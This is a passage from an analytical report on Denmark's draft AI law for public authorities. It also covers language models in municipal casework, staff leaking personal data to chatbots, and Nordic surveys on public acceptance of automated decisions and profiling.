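- The law covered decision support, defined as recommendations that a person weighs in a professional assessment, without the system itself deciding.
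- It also covered retraining and further development, so that data collected for one purpose, such as treating a patient, could be used to train AI.

The redraft has the same general purpose, which Computerworld's *Ekspert* (2026) ("Expert") describes as giving authorities a basis for developing and using AI when they process personal data as part of their tasks.

The February draft would have removed the obstacle that stopped Copenhagen's model, because the city was already responsible for offering training and lacked only clear permission to use AI for it. Permission to use AI would not necessarily have been enough for Gladsaxe, which also needed an exemption from the rule that families must consent before departments merge their data.

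### Objections to the general bill

The general practitioners' society accepted that Denmark needs a general legal basis, but objected mainly that the February draft left the protection of citizens largely to individual ministers. Under Article 23 of the GDPR, a state may restrict people's data rights only through legislative measures, and parliament does not scrutinise ministerial orders as it does acts. The objection is stronger politically than legally, because according to the GDPR's preamble such a measure need not be an act of parliament. But the preamble also requires the measure to be clear, precise and foreseeable, and the society found no concrete minimum requirements in section 4 of the draft.

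The society also noticed two slips in the wording. The GDPR lists what a restriction must specify "at least, where relevant", but section 4 said only "where relevant", which the society took as a sign of a weaker standard. The notes to the bill described restrictions on the rights in Articles 15 to 22, but section 4 stopped at Article 21 and so left out Article 22, on automated decisions.

The society also feared that the broad purpose in the bill would in practice replace the usual check that a new use of data is compatible with the original one. It distinguished between using patients' data for the treatment they came for and using the data to train an algorithm for something else. The Norwegian Data Protection Authority had made the same distinction when it doubted that Nav could train its model on old sick-leave cases.

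Critics of both drafts raised concerns about human control. According to the notes to the first draft, staff may give the system's assessment more weight than their own, and the line between decision support and an automated decision remains unsettled. The society wanted the law to specify the conditions that ensure a real human assessment, especially where staff sort or refer patients under time pressure. In September David Ulrik Kristiansen, founder of Mimer Cybersecurity, said the redraft's requirements for human control were unclear and that it "invites unlawful practice". If he is right, authorities could follow the new law and still break Article 22 of the GDPR, which a Danish act cannot override.

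The Danish Data Protection Agency said it would review the redrafted bill and look closely at what had changed since the first consultation, according to Telecompaper's *Denmark publishes draft bill on use of AI by public organisations*. The agency's view will carry weight, since the bill exists largely because of its opinions. On 28 October, Computerworld's *AI buldrer ind i den kommunale sagsbehandling* (2026) ("AI rumbles into municipal casework") still described the bill as a coming law.

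### One general law or many special ones?

Küçüksu and Olsen compare three ways of providing the legal basis. The first is a new rule for each system, as with the student grant act. It has been the safest way to bring a system into use, but it takes up lawmakers' time whenever an authority wants something new. In its response to a proposed EU revision of digital rules, KL also complains that creating separate Danish legal bases is complex and delays the use of AI.

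The second way is to add AI provisions to each sector's law, as the employment order and the elderly-care bill do. Such rules can suit the sector, but Küçüksu and Olsen warn that they can leave gaps when work falls under two laws. For example, one municipal employee may help a woman bathe under the Elderly Act and dress her wound under the Health Act. If only the Elderly Act allowed speech recognition, the employee could dictate only the notes about the bathing.

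They prefer the third option, a general law that sets the principles and lets ministers add rules for their own fields. To keep these rules consistent, they propose that ministries coordinate them, perhaps through a committee. They also want the law to name uses of AI that it does not permit, but note that this is difficult because the EU AI Act prevents member states from restricting AI systems beyond what the Act allows. A Danish law can probably still leave a use unauthorised, since authorities depend on national law for their legal basis under the GDPR.

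The main argument against a general law is that it reduces democratic control over how people's rights are protected. Jørgensen and Pedersen (2026), in *Menneskerettigheder & AI* ("Human rights and AI"), see a paradox in AI regulation meant to be flexible, because it moves the weighing of those rights from the legislature to those who use the technology. They conclude that such rules require effective supervision and citizens who can react when the protection fails. Jørgensen is a senior researcher at the Danish Institute for Human Rights, which had brought the case against STAR's use of origin.

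Denmark did not fully meet the first condition in 2026. In early August it had still not named a national supervisor for the EU's AI Act, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) ("EU rules for AI apply, but a Danish way to complain is missing"). The Danish Data Protection Agency still supervised the GDPR, but people had nowhere in Denmark to file a complaint under the AI Act. The second condition is hard to meet if people are told about the model only through a notice in a privacy policy.

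A special law gives parliament something concrete to judge, such as one supplement for one group of students, but parliament may still not look closely, as the notes on page 212 of the 2019 employment bill showed. With a general law, members vote once, without seeing any of the systems that will follow. That seems acceptable for transcription or sorting documents, where the risk is too low to justify passing an act for each tool. The argument for a separate vote is much stronger when a model picks out residents who have not asked for anything, because whether to contact them at all is a political question.

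Küçüksu and Olsen describe several projects that failed for reasons other than the lack of a legal basis. An AI system that the municipality of Horsens used in checks for benefit fraud had too high an error rate. Another project, meant to speed up decisions on cleaning help for residents, ended because it had too little data. A third became too expensive given how little people used it.

### Language models enter casework

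Unlike Asta or the Gladsaxe model, the tools that municipalities want in 2026 use language models, which are programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and can produce and rework text. In a welfare office, a language model can summarise a long file, draft a letter, suggest what to do next or, together with speech recognition, turn a recorded conversation into notes. Küçüksu and Olsen mention Legalese, an earlier project to find similar cases and precedents, which fell short because many cases were too complex for the language technology of the time. Language models have since become far more capable.

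The new tools also avoid some of the legal problems of the old ones. An authority can buy a finished language model, so it doesn't have to train one on old cases, which was the step that stopped Nav. The model can work with the file of one person whose case is already open, so nobody has to search the records of a whole population. But it still processes personal data, so it needs a legal basis.

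In October 2026 the Norwegian Data Protection Authority concluded in a report that the municipalities of Kongsvinger, Stange and Ringsaker can use AI in child welfare, according to Blom (2026), in *Historisk KI-gjennomgang* ("Historic AI review"). Child welfare is the field where all the Danish models failed. Erlend Methi, the authority's legal director, hopes the report will be useful to other municipalities considering AI. The report came from a sandbox project and is guidance rather than a licence, so each municipality remains responsible for its own use. In Sweden, IMY also ran a sandbox project with Kalmar municipality, which led to a report in 2026.

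Danish state authorities have looked at Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office software. A legal memo published by Statens It, the state's IT agency, concludes that authorities do not process data unlawfully if they use Copilot only for the purposes defined in its impact assessment. The memo adds that some doubt remains because courts and regulators have yet to decide such cases. It is unclear, for example, how thoroughly an authority must check that the supplier did not train its model on unlawfully collected data.

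Social workers expect the general law to speed up the change. It could help them with everything from administrative tasks to recommendations about the next step in a case. Marie Vithen, deputy chair of the Danish Association of Social Workers, sees opportunities but also warns of the consequences. In all the new Danish rules, social workers' judgement is meant to be the safeguard.

### Staff and public chatbots

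Public employees started using AI services without waiting for the new laws. Between early 2024 and October 2026, the Danish Data Protection Agency received at least 77 reports of data breaches in which someone had shared personal data with AI services such as ChatGPT, 49 of them in 2026. B.T.'s *Tilsyn ser flere sager om deling af personoplysninger med AI* (2026) ("Regulator sees more cases of sharing personal data with AI") reports these figures, which the broadcaster TV 2 obtained through a request for access. The shared data included names, personal identity numbers and health information. In one case, an employee of an after-school club uploaded pictures of the children to make funny football images for the World Cup.

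The 2026 figure averages about five reports a month, up from just over one a month in 2024 and 2025. Part of the rise may be because employers are paying more attention. The true number of incidents is surely much higher, since employers can report only what they discover, and few would notice a caseworker pasting a paragraph into a website on a private phone.

The Danish Data Protection Agency reported on 1 December 2026, in *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* ("Sharper focus on unintended use of personal data in AI"), that most of the organisations had internal guidelines and had tried to make staff aware of them. Some employees still used services they were not allowed to use, or entered personal data into approved services against the rules. The agency concluded that guidelines alone are often not enough. It wants organisations that handle a lot of personal data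 to add technical barriers where possible and to check that they work, for example by logging employees' use of AI and taking random samples.

The agency had reached a similar view in a case about Kerteminde municipality. In June 2026, after press reports that the municipality used AI to prepare cases and write texts, the agency opened an investigation on its own initiative, although it had told Amnesty's researchers that it could act only on inquiries or complaints. Kerteminde had limited its computers to one AI service, prohibited staff from using it for casework or personal data, and carried out a general risk assessment. The agency reminded the municipality that instructions and bans are generally not enough. It closed the case without further action and without reviewing the rest of the risk assessment.

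The breaches strengthen the argument for authorising AI tools. Caseworkers who paste a file into a public chatbot presumably want a summary or a draft, and a municipality that offers no lawful way to get one is relying on their restraint. An approved tool also lets the employer log how staff use it. But some caseworkers broke the rules against entering personal data, so there is reason to doubt that staff will follow a rule limiting AI to "support" when nobody checks.

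### When a summary does the work of a score

A summary of a case file can have the same effect as a high or low risk score, even though it contains no number and predicts nothing, because writing one means deciding what matters. Suppose a child's file has 200 entries and the summary includes ten. If an earlier notification about violence is among the ten, the caseworker will probably look closer. If it is not, the case may seem routine. Either way, the caseworker may not know that a choice was made.

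A calculation with invented rates illustrates the size of the problem. Municipality X, which tested a model for sorting emails, received about 7,000 notifications a year. Suppose that 10% of the files contain a fact that would change the caseworker's judgement, that the summary omits this fact in 3% of those files, and that caseworkers open the full file in one case out of three. Caseworkers would then miss the fact for 7,000 × 0.10 × 0.03 × 2/3 = 14 children a year, or 21 if they stopped opening the full files.

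Whether 14 is too many depends on how many such facts caseworkers miss on their own. It is difficult to read a long file within the 24 hours allowed for a notification, and a tired reader who overlooked 5% of the decisive facts would miss 35. A summary could well be safer. To find out, a municipality would have to check both the summaries and the caseworkers' own reading for omissions against complete readings of the same files.

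A suggested next step is similar to a score. Sweden's assessment tool for jobseekers recommended one of three courses of action, which amounts to a score with two thresholds. A language model that reads a file and suggests closing the case, offering support or opening an investigation gives the same kind of recommendation, but no one has trained it on the outcomes of earlier cases or chosen the thresholds.

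| | Risk score | Summary | Suggested next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the caseworker sees | A number or a flag | A short text | A proposed action |
| What a developer can test it against | Later events, such as a removal from home | The full file | Later events, or experienced caseworkers' choices |
| When the caseworker can check it | Often only months later | At once, by reading the file | Partly at once, partly later |
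| Profiling under the GDPR? | Yes | Depends on what it is asked to bring out | Usually |

The main advantage of a summary is that a caseworker can check it immediately, whereas nobody can look up whether a 15% risk of placement was correct. This only helps if the caseworker has time to check, and the summary is meant to save time. The main disadvantage is that errors are harder to trace. Hansen and colleagues could calculate how the first Notifications in Focus model treated a 17-year-old because it had only nine weights and a constant. A language model has no such formula and may select or word information differently if asked twice.

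Contested information is also harder to keep out of a language model's input. The developers of Notifications in Focus removed ethnicity from their model, and Asta did not use the origin categories. When a language model processes a whole case file, its input includes the person's name, any mention of an interpreter and every remark a previous caseworker made about the family. If earlier notes describe some families more harshly than others, the summary may repeat those descriptions as fact. A municipality could test the effect of the name by giving the tool the same file twice with only the name changed, much as the auditors of Notifications in Focus changed one input at a time.

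Some of these tools may fall under the EU AI Act's exemption for narrow tasks. A presentation of the Act in KL's material on the employment rule gives as examples turning unstructured text into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and finding duplicate applications. Municipality X's email tool is a borderline case because it sorted documents, but did so by how urgently a child might need help.

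Küçüksu and Olsen believe authorities can reduce automation bias through how they design the work. They cite research by Romeo and Conti that recommends training staff to understand how the AI works, showing them several possible outputs to choose between and having someone else verify the results. A tool that suggests the next step in a case could, for example, give reasons for two different courses of action and let the caseworker rank them. This would take longer than accepting a single suggestion, so managers who bought the tool to save time may dislike it.

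Finding mistakes afterwards also requires records. The general practitioners' society asked for systems to log automatically what data the model had access to, what it produced and which version was running. Recording the version is especially important for language models, because suppliers update them and an authority may be unable to recreate the version that produced a particular summary. The society expected the EU AI Act's own logging rules for high-risk systems to apply from August 2026. Those rules have been postponed to December 2027, so Danish ministers will have to require such logs themselves if municipalities are to keep them before then.

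## What surveys and research say about public acceptance

The new Danish rules make caseworkers' judgement the safeguard, and surveys suggest that most people also want a human to decide. Answers vary greatly by task. Many people would let a computer settle a tax return but object to one deciding whether to grant income support or remove a child from home. Most of these surveys cover automated decisions or AI in general, and only a few cover profiling.

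### Taxes, citizenship and income support

The best evidence on automated decisions comes from Sweden, because it uses a random sample of residents rather than a web panel. In autumn 2024 the SOM Institute at the University of Gothenburg sent its annual questionnaire to 3,750 people aged 16 to 90, and 1,801 (50%) answered. *Can Automation Increase Quality of Government*, by Sundberg, Wihlborg and Denk, analysed what people expected to change if computers took over decisions from public servants. The table shows the share who agreed completely or partly with each statement.

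| Statement | Tax returns | Citizenship | Income support |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is appropriate for computers to decide | 77% | 25% | 29% |
| Decisions become more reliable | 72% | 36% | 46% |
| Decisions become more impartial | 79% | 65% | 67% |
| People's situation gets less consideration | 75% | 76% | 75% |
| Decisions become less transparent | 71% | 71% | 69% |

Two thirds of Swedes expect a computer to be more impartial about income support, but fewer than three in ten think it should decide. They expect it to overlook people's circumstances equally often in taxation, income support and citizenship, so support for automated decisions probably differs because this matters more to them in some areas than in others. An ordinary tax return leaves little to overlook, whereas income support depends on a household's whole situation. Experience may also matter, since nearly everyone has filed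 a tax return and few have applied for income support or citizenship.

The survey also found that 77% of people did not know that computers already make some public decisions, close to the 80% in 2018. Municipalities have been especially eager to automate income support, as Trelleborg did. They have therefore automated decisions that most residents consider unsuitable for automation, mostly without residents noticing.

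Sundberg, Wihlborg and Denk (2025), in *Attityder till automatiserat beslutsfattande i offentlig sektor* ("Attitudes to automated decision-making in the public sector"), found small political differences in the same answers. People on the left were somewhat more negative than those on the right, especially about citizenship and income support.

### Competence and the right to decide

In *Danskerne og kunstig intelligens i det offentlige* ("Danes and artificial intelligence in the public sector"), Sandberg, de Vreese and van Dalen (2026) asked how good AI is at a task and, separately, who should decide. The polling firm Epinion surveyed 1,300 members of its web panel in December 2025, matched to the population by age, sex and region.

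For speeding fines, 70% thought AI was at least as good as a human, but 52% still wanted mainly humans to decide. Many people therefore want humans to decide even when they think AI is at least as competent. For the forced removal of children, 93% wanted mainly humans to decide, but this may be because they doubted AI's competence, since only 16% thought it was at least as good as a human at ethical decisions.

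The 93% combines people who want humans to decide alone with people who would accept a little help from AI, so it does not mean that Danes reject decision support in child protection. A caseworker who looks at a risk score before deciding could fit the second answer, at least if the decision is really the caseworker's.

The researchers also described specific situations and asked whether it would be a good idea to use AI tools with increasing powers.

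| Role of the AI | Building permit for a bathroom | Doctor's visit for a rash |
|---|---|---|
| Simple chatbot that helps or advises | 86% | 58% |
| Personal assistant | 68% | 38% |
| Decides at once (the permit, or a diagnosis and prescription) | 32% | 19% |

Two thirds of respondents did not want an immediate decision by AI on the permit, even though they knew a human would take about 40 days. Part of the decline down the table may come from the design, since the researchers always listed the tools from simplest to most powerful so that the order would signal rising complexity.

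Age made no significant difference in these two situations. People who often used generative AI privately were more willing to use it with the authorities, and people with a negative view of AI were much less willing. Of those with a negative view, 11% would let AI decide on the permit, compared with 49% of those with a positive view.

### An experiment on child protection in Finland

*Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports survey experiments with 842 top-level public administrators and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens in Finland. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about an automated system in child protection, including whether its algorithm was open and whether a human had discretion over the decision. Both openness and human discretion made the system seem more legitimate, and both had a larger effect on administrators than on citizens.

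This result was partly unexpected, because *AI in the Public Eye*, a conference abstract on the citizen experiment, had predicted that openness would matter more to the public than to civil servants. Civil servants may find it easier than the public does to imagine how they could use an explanation, for example by checking it against a file. If the result holds elsewhere, civil servants who judge a safeguard by how much it reassures them will overestimate how much it reassures the public.

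The experiment shows that these features increase a system's legitimacy, but most people could still reject the system. Participants also judged a description in which the human was certain to have discretion. In a real office, a caseworker may have the right to overrule a model but seldom use it.

### What people think of need prediction

In the Swedish part of an international survey, people responded fairly positively to a model much like the one that caused the uproar in Gladsaxe. Kaun, Larsson and Masso (2024), in *Automation scenarios*, surveyed 1,000 people in Sweden, 1,500 in Estonia and 2,001 in Germany in October and November 2021. They described two welfare models:

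- An employment service scores jobseekers from a 20-item questionnaire and assigns them to different kinds of support.
- A social service scores the risk that a child will come to harm, using the family's history, education, income and housing area. The score automatically triggers measures such as a home visit.

Respondents rated statements about each model from 1 to 4, so 2.5 is neutral. Swedes gave the jobseeker model 2.35 on average and the child model 2.90. The model's task mattered more than the country, since average ratings of the same model differed by at most 0.20 between the three countries, while the Swedish averages for the two models differed by 0.55. The researchers attribute Swedish support for the child model to the country's strong regard for children's rights and its trust in social services, but the survey did not test this explanation.

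The child model went further than Gladsaxe's plan, in which staff would have checked each flag first. The contrast suggests that Danes were reacting partly to how they learned of the idea. The Swedish respondents read a short text about protecting children that did not mention a minister, a "ghetto" plan or their own records. A favourable answer to such a text is weak evidence that parents would accept a visit.

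Sandberg and colleagues surveyed Danes about a real algorithm for older people. The algorithm, from Køge and one of the signature projects, used data on people receiving home care and nursing to predict hospital admissions. In the survey, 40% agreed that using AI on sensitive data in such cases should be legal, 35% disagreed and 24% were neutral.

The survey's wording probably favoured the model. Respondents were told that it predicted about half of all admissions with an accuracy of about 80%, and that it therefore worked rather well. If 80% is the share of all people classified correctly, and 10% of people go into hospital, the model misses 5% of everyone and wrongly flags another 15%. Only one flag in four is then correct, and a rule that never flagged anyone would be 90% accurate. Support might well have been lower if respondents had been given such figures, though an unnecessary visit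 from a nurse does little harm.

Researchers seldom ask how many false positives people would accept. In one exception, *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), researchers asked a representative sample of Finns what rate would be justifiable when authorities screen air or sea passengers for criminals and terrorists. A similar question about benefit checks would show whether the public shares the agencies' view of what is proportionate.

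### Three accounts of trust

Norway's digitalisation strategy for 2024 to 2030 lists high trust among the country's advantages in adopting AI, according to the consultancy Ramboll (2026). The reasoning is that people who trust the authorities give them freedom to experiment. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), which uses the 2025 trust survey, supports this at the level of individuals, reporting that people who trust their government tend to expect more benefits from its use of AI.

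People in high-trust countries are not necessarily more optimistic about government use of AI, the OECD found when it asked whether the technology would meet six expectations, such as lower costs and fair treatment. On average, 35% of people were not confident that it would meet any of them. Norway is among the countries where more than 40% had low confidence, even though trust in its national government is well above average. Ramboll also found that Norwegians' trust in AI was rather low, especially in public services.

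Trust can also fall while authorities are relying on it. Sandberg and colleagues cite figures from ADD, a Danish research project on algorithms and democracy, showing that support for digitalising the public sector fell by 16 percentage points between 2023 and 2025. Trust that authorities handle citizens' data responsibly fell by 11 points.

According to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, people accept a flow of information when it follows the norms of the setting in which they shared it. A patient expects a dentist to tell a specialist about a bad tooth, but not to tell the child protection service about a missed appointment. In this view, a patient's trust in the dentist does not entitle the municipality to use the dentist's records for something else.

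Some survey results fit this account. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen (2025) found that the share of people aged 75 or over who felt safe communicating with authorities through the state's digital mailbox rose from 43% in 2017 to 75% in 2025. Users know what the mailbox is for, and it does what they expect. The OECD found that 52% of people think agencies use personal data only for legitimate purposes, while 32% are confident that government AI will protect data from misuse. The two questions differ, so the gap is only suggestive.

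Contextual integrity has a harder time explaining opposition to the Køge model, which used data on people in care to improve their care but was still opposed by a third of Danes. The survey question mentioned the population register and the regulator's objection, which may have made this use of the data seem further from its original setting than it was.

A third account holds that trust makes people less watchful. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann described trust as a way of reducing complexity, so a person who trusts an institution need not examine everything it does. Journalists, regulators and lawyers then have to do the checking. Swedes' persistent ignorance of automated decisions fits this account, as does the fact that the control models became widely known through press investigations. However, people may also be unaware because authorities tell them little, and none of these surveys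 tested whether trusting people know less.

The OECD's analysis adds indirect support for the idea that many people may be content not to monitor government AI themselves if they believe somebody else does. Confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately was the strongest predictor of optimism about government AI. People with this confidence expected 0.75 more of six possible good results than otherwise similar people, compared with 0.25 more for those who believed agencies use data legitimately. In Finland, 56% had confidence in regulation, against an OECD average of 42%.

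Kaun and colleagues found that people with more trust in institutions were more sceptical of the models, although in Sweden this was not statistically significant for the jobseeker model. This seems to contradict both the first and the third account. Trusting people may prefer the officials they already trust. The method may also explain the result, because the researchers controlled for how suitable people thought automated decisions were in general. If trust makes people see automation as more suitable, the trust figure excludes that part of its effect, and only what remains can appear as scepticism.

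These results make the freedom account the least secure basis for policy, since general trust does not guarantee that people will accept a particular model. In a press release on the science news service idw, Kaun and colleagues call for citizens to learn their rights over data used in automated decisions and to influence how authorities design the systems. Riikka Koulu, who studied the drafting of Finland's automation rules, puts more weight on institutions. In the University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers*, she suggests that Finland's long constitutional tradition may protect people against the idea that everything must become digital.

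### Caseworkers and their managers

Caseworkers' acceptance depends largely on whether they can understand and question a model. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of international research, summarises interviews with professionals about Sweden's assessment tool for jobseekers, published by Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson in 2024. The interviewees were mostly negative, criticising the lack of transparency, hard-to-interpret results, staff's limited knowledge of AI and the failure to involve those concerned.

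The caseworkers in Lyngby-Taarbæk made the same complaint more mildly, perhaps because they were freer to ignore a score they could not explain.

These small interview studies show reasons for resistance but can't show how common it is. The Finnish experiment had far more participants, but they were top-level administrators, who decide whether to introduce a model and rarely have to justify its result to a parent. Their support for a transparent system is therefore weak evidence of whether the staff who use it will agree.

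### The people being profiled

National surveys mostly record the opinions of people whom a model is unlikely to flag. If 3% of adults received income support, a sample of 1,800 would include about 54 of them, and any percentage for this group would have a margin of error of up to 13 points. The question about citizenship has the same problem, because most respondents in Sweden are citizens.

The available figures suggest that people more exposed to the models are more sceptical. Sandberg and colleagues found that Danes on lower incomes were less willing to use AI tools in the public sector. Across the OECD, 40% of people who feel they may face discrimination and 37% of the financially insecure were not confident of any of the six good results. These shares are only 5 and 2 points above the overall average, and they are not Nordic figures. The gap by education was larger, at 42% for people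 with little education and 28% for the highly educated.

In Kaun and colleagues' survey, however, highly educated people were more sceptical of the jobseeker model than others. They may expect government AI to work well in general but dislike this way of sorting the unemployed.

*Automatically disadvantaged* (Max Planck Society, 2025) summarises surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain about AI in decisions on social benefits. Benefit claimants were more sceptical than non-claimants. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants trusted AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

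*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* explains that AI can shorten the wait for people who urgently need money, but that systems built to detect fraud may wrongly refuse more of them. Someone who has never waited for a benefit may misjudge both the value of speed and the harm of a refusal. This matters for officials and politicians, who may assume they know what claimants want.

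The result may not transfer fully to the Nordic countries, where universal benefits make almost everyone a recipient at some point. Of these recipients, people on income support have to document their finances every month, but parents on child benefit do not. Amnesty's focus groups give some idea of how benefit control can feel, but they were too small to represent everyone the models score. Nordic researchers could adapt the American and British design by sampling from the benefit registers and comparing three groups with everyone else: parents with an open child protection case, recent immigrants and the long-term unemployed.

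### Wording, use and more capable AI

Small changes in wording can produce very different survey results. Sandberg and colleagues cite a survey by Rambøll and Dansk IT, an association of IT professionals, in which 28% of Danes accepted AI for "personal guidance" online. In their own survey, 83% thought it was a good idea for a simple chatbot to advise them on the rules for a building project. A specific question tells people which case to judge instead of leaving them to imagine the best or worst one.

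People may also use AI more without trusting it more. *The use of AI is increasing* (Elbrønd, 2026) reports that the share of Danes who had used generative AI privately rose from 33% in October 2023 to 62% in December 2025, while trust in the technology hardly changed. The stronger support among frequent users therefore does not show that use creates trust, since people who already support AI may use it more. Using a chatbot is also voluntary, unlike being subject to a benefit check.

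Information and discussion may matter more for public acceptance than using AI does. In February 2024 the foundation TrygFonden (2024) gathered 356 Danes, representative by age, sex and region, for a weekend of information and debate about AI. Afterwards, a majority were positive about it. They were judging AI in general, though, and after a weekend with experts, which is a very different experience from getting a letter from the control unit.

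Much of the international research on algorithms and fairness comes from countries with other kinds of welfare state. Of the 39 studies reviewed in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), 23 took place in the United States. The Finnish experiment suggests that the findings on openness and human control also apply in a Nordic country, at least in child protection.

Few of the Nordic surveys deal with AI more capable than today's tools. The SOM questionnaire still refers to decisions made by "a computer" so that researchers can compare answers over time, but respondents may think of fixed rules more than of a system that reads a whole case file. ADD came closer in 2025, when it asked Danes about a doctor's practice where artificial general intelligence replaced the human, using cameras, sensors and the patient's own description to diagnose and prescribe medicine. A third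 (33%) would choose such a practice, compared with the 19% in Sandberg and colleagues' survey who wanted an AI to diagnose a rash and write the prescription. The two questions differ too much to show that people trust more advanced AI more.

Better performance would win over some people. In a 2024 survey by the Confederation of Danish Industry, 87% accepted AI in the public sector only if it reduced errors in casework. To show that a model does this, an authority would also have to count the errors its caseworkers make. But 40% said that AI must never make mistakes, a condition no model can meet.
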